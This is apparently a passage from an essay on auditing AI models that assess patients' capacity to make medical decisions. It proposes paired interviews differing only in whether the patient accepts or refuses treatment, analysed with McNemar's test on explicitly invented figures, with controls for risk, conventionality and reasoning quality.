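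The most useful difference between an AI judge and a doctor is that an auditor can repeat the AI's assessment. A doctor can't interview a patient again as if she had said yes, but a model can assess the same transcript afresh, with one sentence changed, as many times as anyone likes. The repetition is not always exact, because some models don't let users turn off the randomness in their answers. Sun and colleagues could do so for most of their models, but not for GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3.5 Flash. An auditor would need to run each transcript several times, and to start again whenever the developer changed the model.

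### The paired-interview experiment

Researchers could use the two-version experiment that would suit human assessors to test whether a model judges the patient's choice instead of the decision-making process. They could write 100 pairs of interviews that differ only in whether the patient accepts or refuses the recommended treatment.

The hard part is writing reasons that fit both answers. If a woman talks only about her dread of hospital, her reasons support refusing surgery but not agreeing to it, so changing her choice also changes the quality of her reasoning. The interview therefore has to include considerations on both sides. She might say that she dreads months on a ward after what her husband went through, but would love to see her granddaughter finish school. She could then accept or refuse surgery without contradicting herself.

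Suppose, with invented figures, that a model finds incapacity in 31 of the 100 refusals and 12 of the 100 acceptances. The pairs divide like this:

| | Acceptance: incapable | Acceptance: capable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal: incapable** | 9 | 22 | 31 |
| **Refusal: capable** | 3 | 66 | 69 |
| **Total** | 12 | 88 | 100 |

In 75 pairs the choice made no difference to the verdict. In 22 pairs the patient failed only when she refused, and in 3 she failed only when she accepted. If the choice had no effect, those 25 pairs should split about evenly. McNemar's test, which Mugu and colleagues used to compare models' answers before and after they reworded the prompts, measures how far the split is from even:

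(22 − 3)² / (22 + 3) = 361 / 25 = 14.4

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If the choice had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 3 would occur in fewer than 2 of 10,000 experiments. Of the 31 refusers who lost the right to decide, 22 would have kept it by agreeing with their doctors.

The researchers would need to know how much of the disagreement was random. The models that Aydogan and colleagues tested repeated at least 94% of their answers a month later. At a rate of 94%, about 6 pairs in 100 would disagree even if the two versions were identical. Those disagreements should split evenly, with about 3 in each direction, so randomness could explain the 3 pairs better than the 22.

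Even a clear result would need interpreting, because under Lord Donaldson's wording, though not MacDonald's, a refusal could decide the case against a patient whose interview left capacity in doubt. The researchers should therefore ask experts who don't know what the patient chose to sort the interviews into clear and doubtful ones. If the model found refusers incapable when their interviews showed they were plainly able to decide, it would be breaking the rule under either wording.

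### Controls

Refusing surgery is usually more dangerous than accepting it, so the model might be applying a higher standard of capacity to riskier choices. That would still be contrary to the Act, but it is a different fault from distrusting unusual people. A control can distinguish the two by holding the risk fixed and varying only how conventional the choice is.

In this control, a patient with an invented illness chooses between tablets and injections, which work equally well and have equally bad side effects. The doctor recommends neither. The patient always chooses the tablets, for the same reasons. According to the notes, nine in ten patients choose tablets in one version and one in ten in the other. If the model more often judges that she lacks capacity when her choice is rare, it is comparing her with other people. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) has a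 useful checklist for writing such cases: neither option can be obviously inferior, both must be legally defensible, and there must be a clear reason why the decision can't wait.

If the model judged patients who refused treatment to lack capacity more often, but treated common and rare choices alike, the cause might be the danger of refusing or deference to doctors. Researchers could distinguish these by changing which of two equally safe treatments the doctor recommends.

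A model could also pass all these tests without assessing how anyone decides. A program that found incapacity in everyone with dementia would give the same verdict on both versions of every interview, and McNemar's test would show no difference. The experiment therefore also needs pairs in which the choice stays the same and the reasoning changes. In one version, the 80-year-old woman understands that she has a tumour. In the other, she insists that the scan belongs to the patient in the next bed. A model that applies a process test should give different verdicts on the two versions, whether she accepts the operation or refuses it.

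No published study seems to have run the paired-interview experiment on a language model. The closest design is in *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a factorial experiment on how clinical models respond when patients state their preferences. It didn't study capacity, and its first run used only two cases in one phase and one in the other, although the researchers started from 98,759 health workers' notes. Its method of building cases from real notes would suit the paired interviews, since invented patients tend to explain themselves more clearly than real ones.

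Human assessors could judge the same interviews, as long as each assessor saw only one version of any pair. Without that comparison, a 19-point gap would show that a model was breaking the unwise-decision rule, but not whether the doctors and social workers it might replace were breaking it more often.
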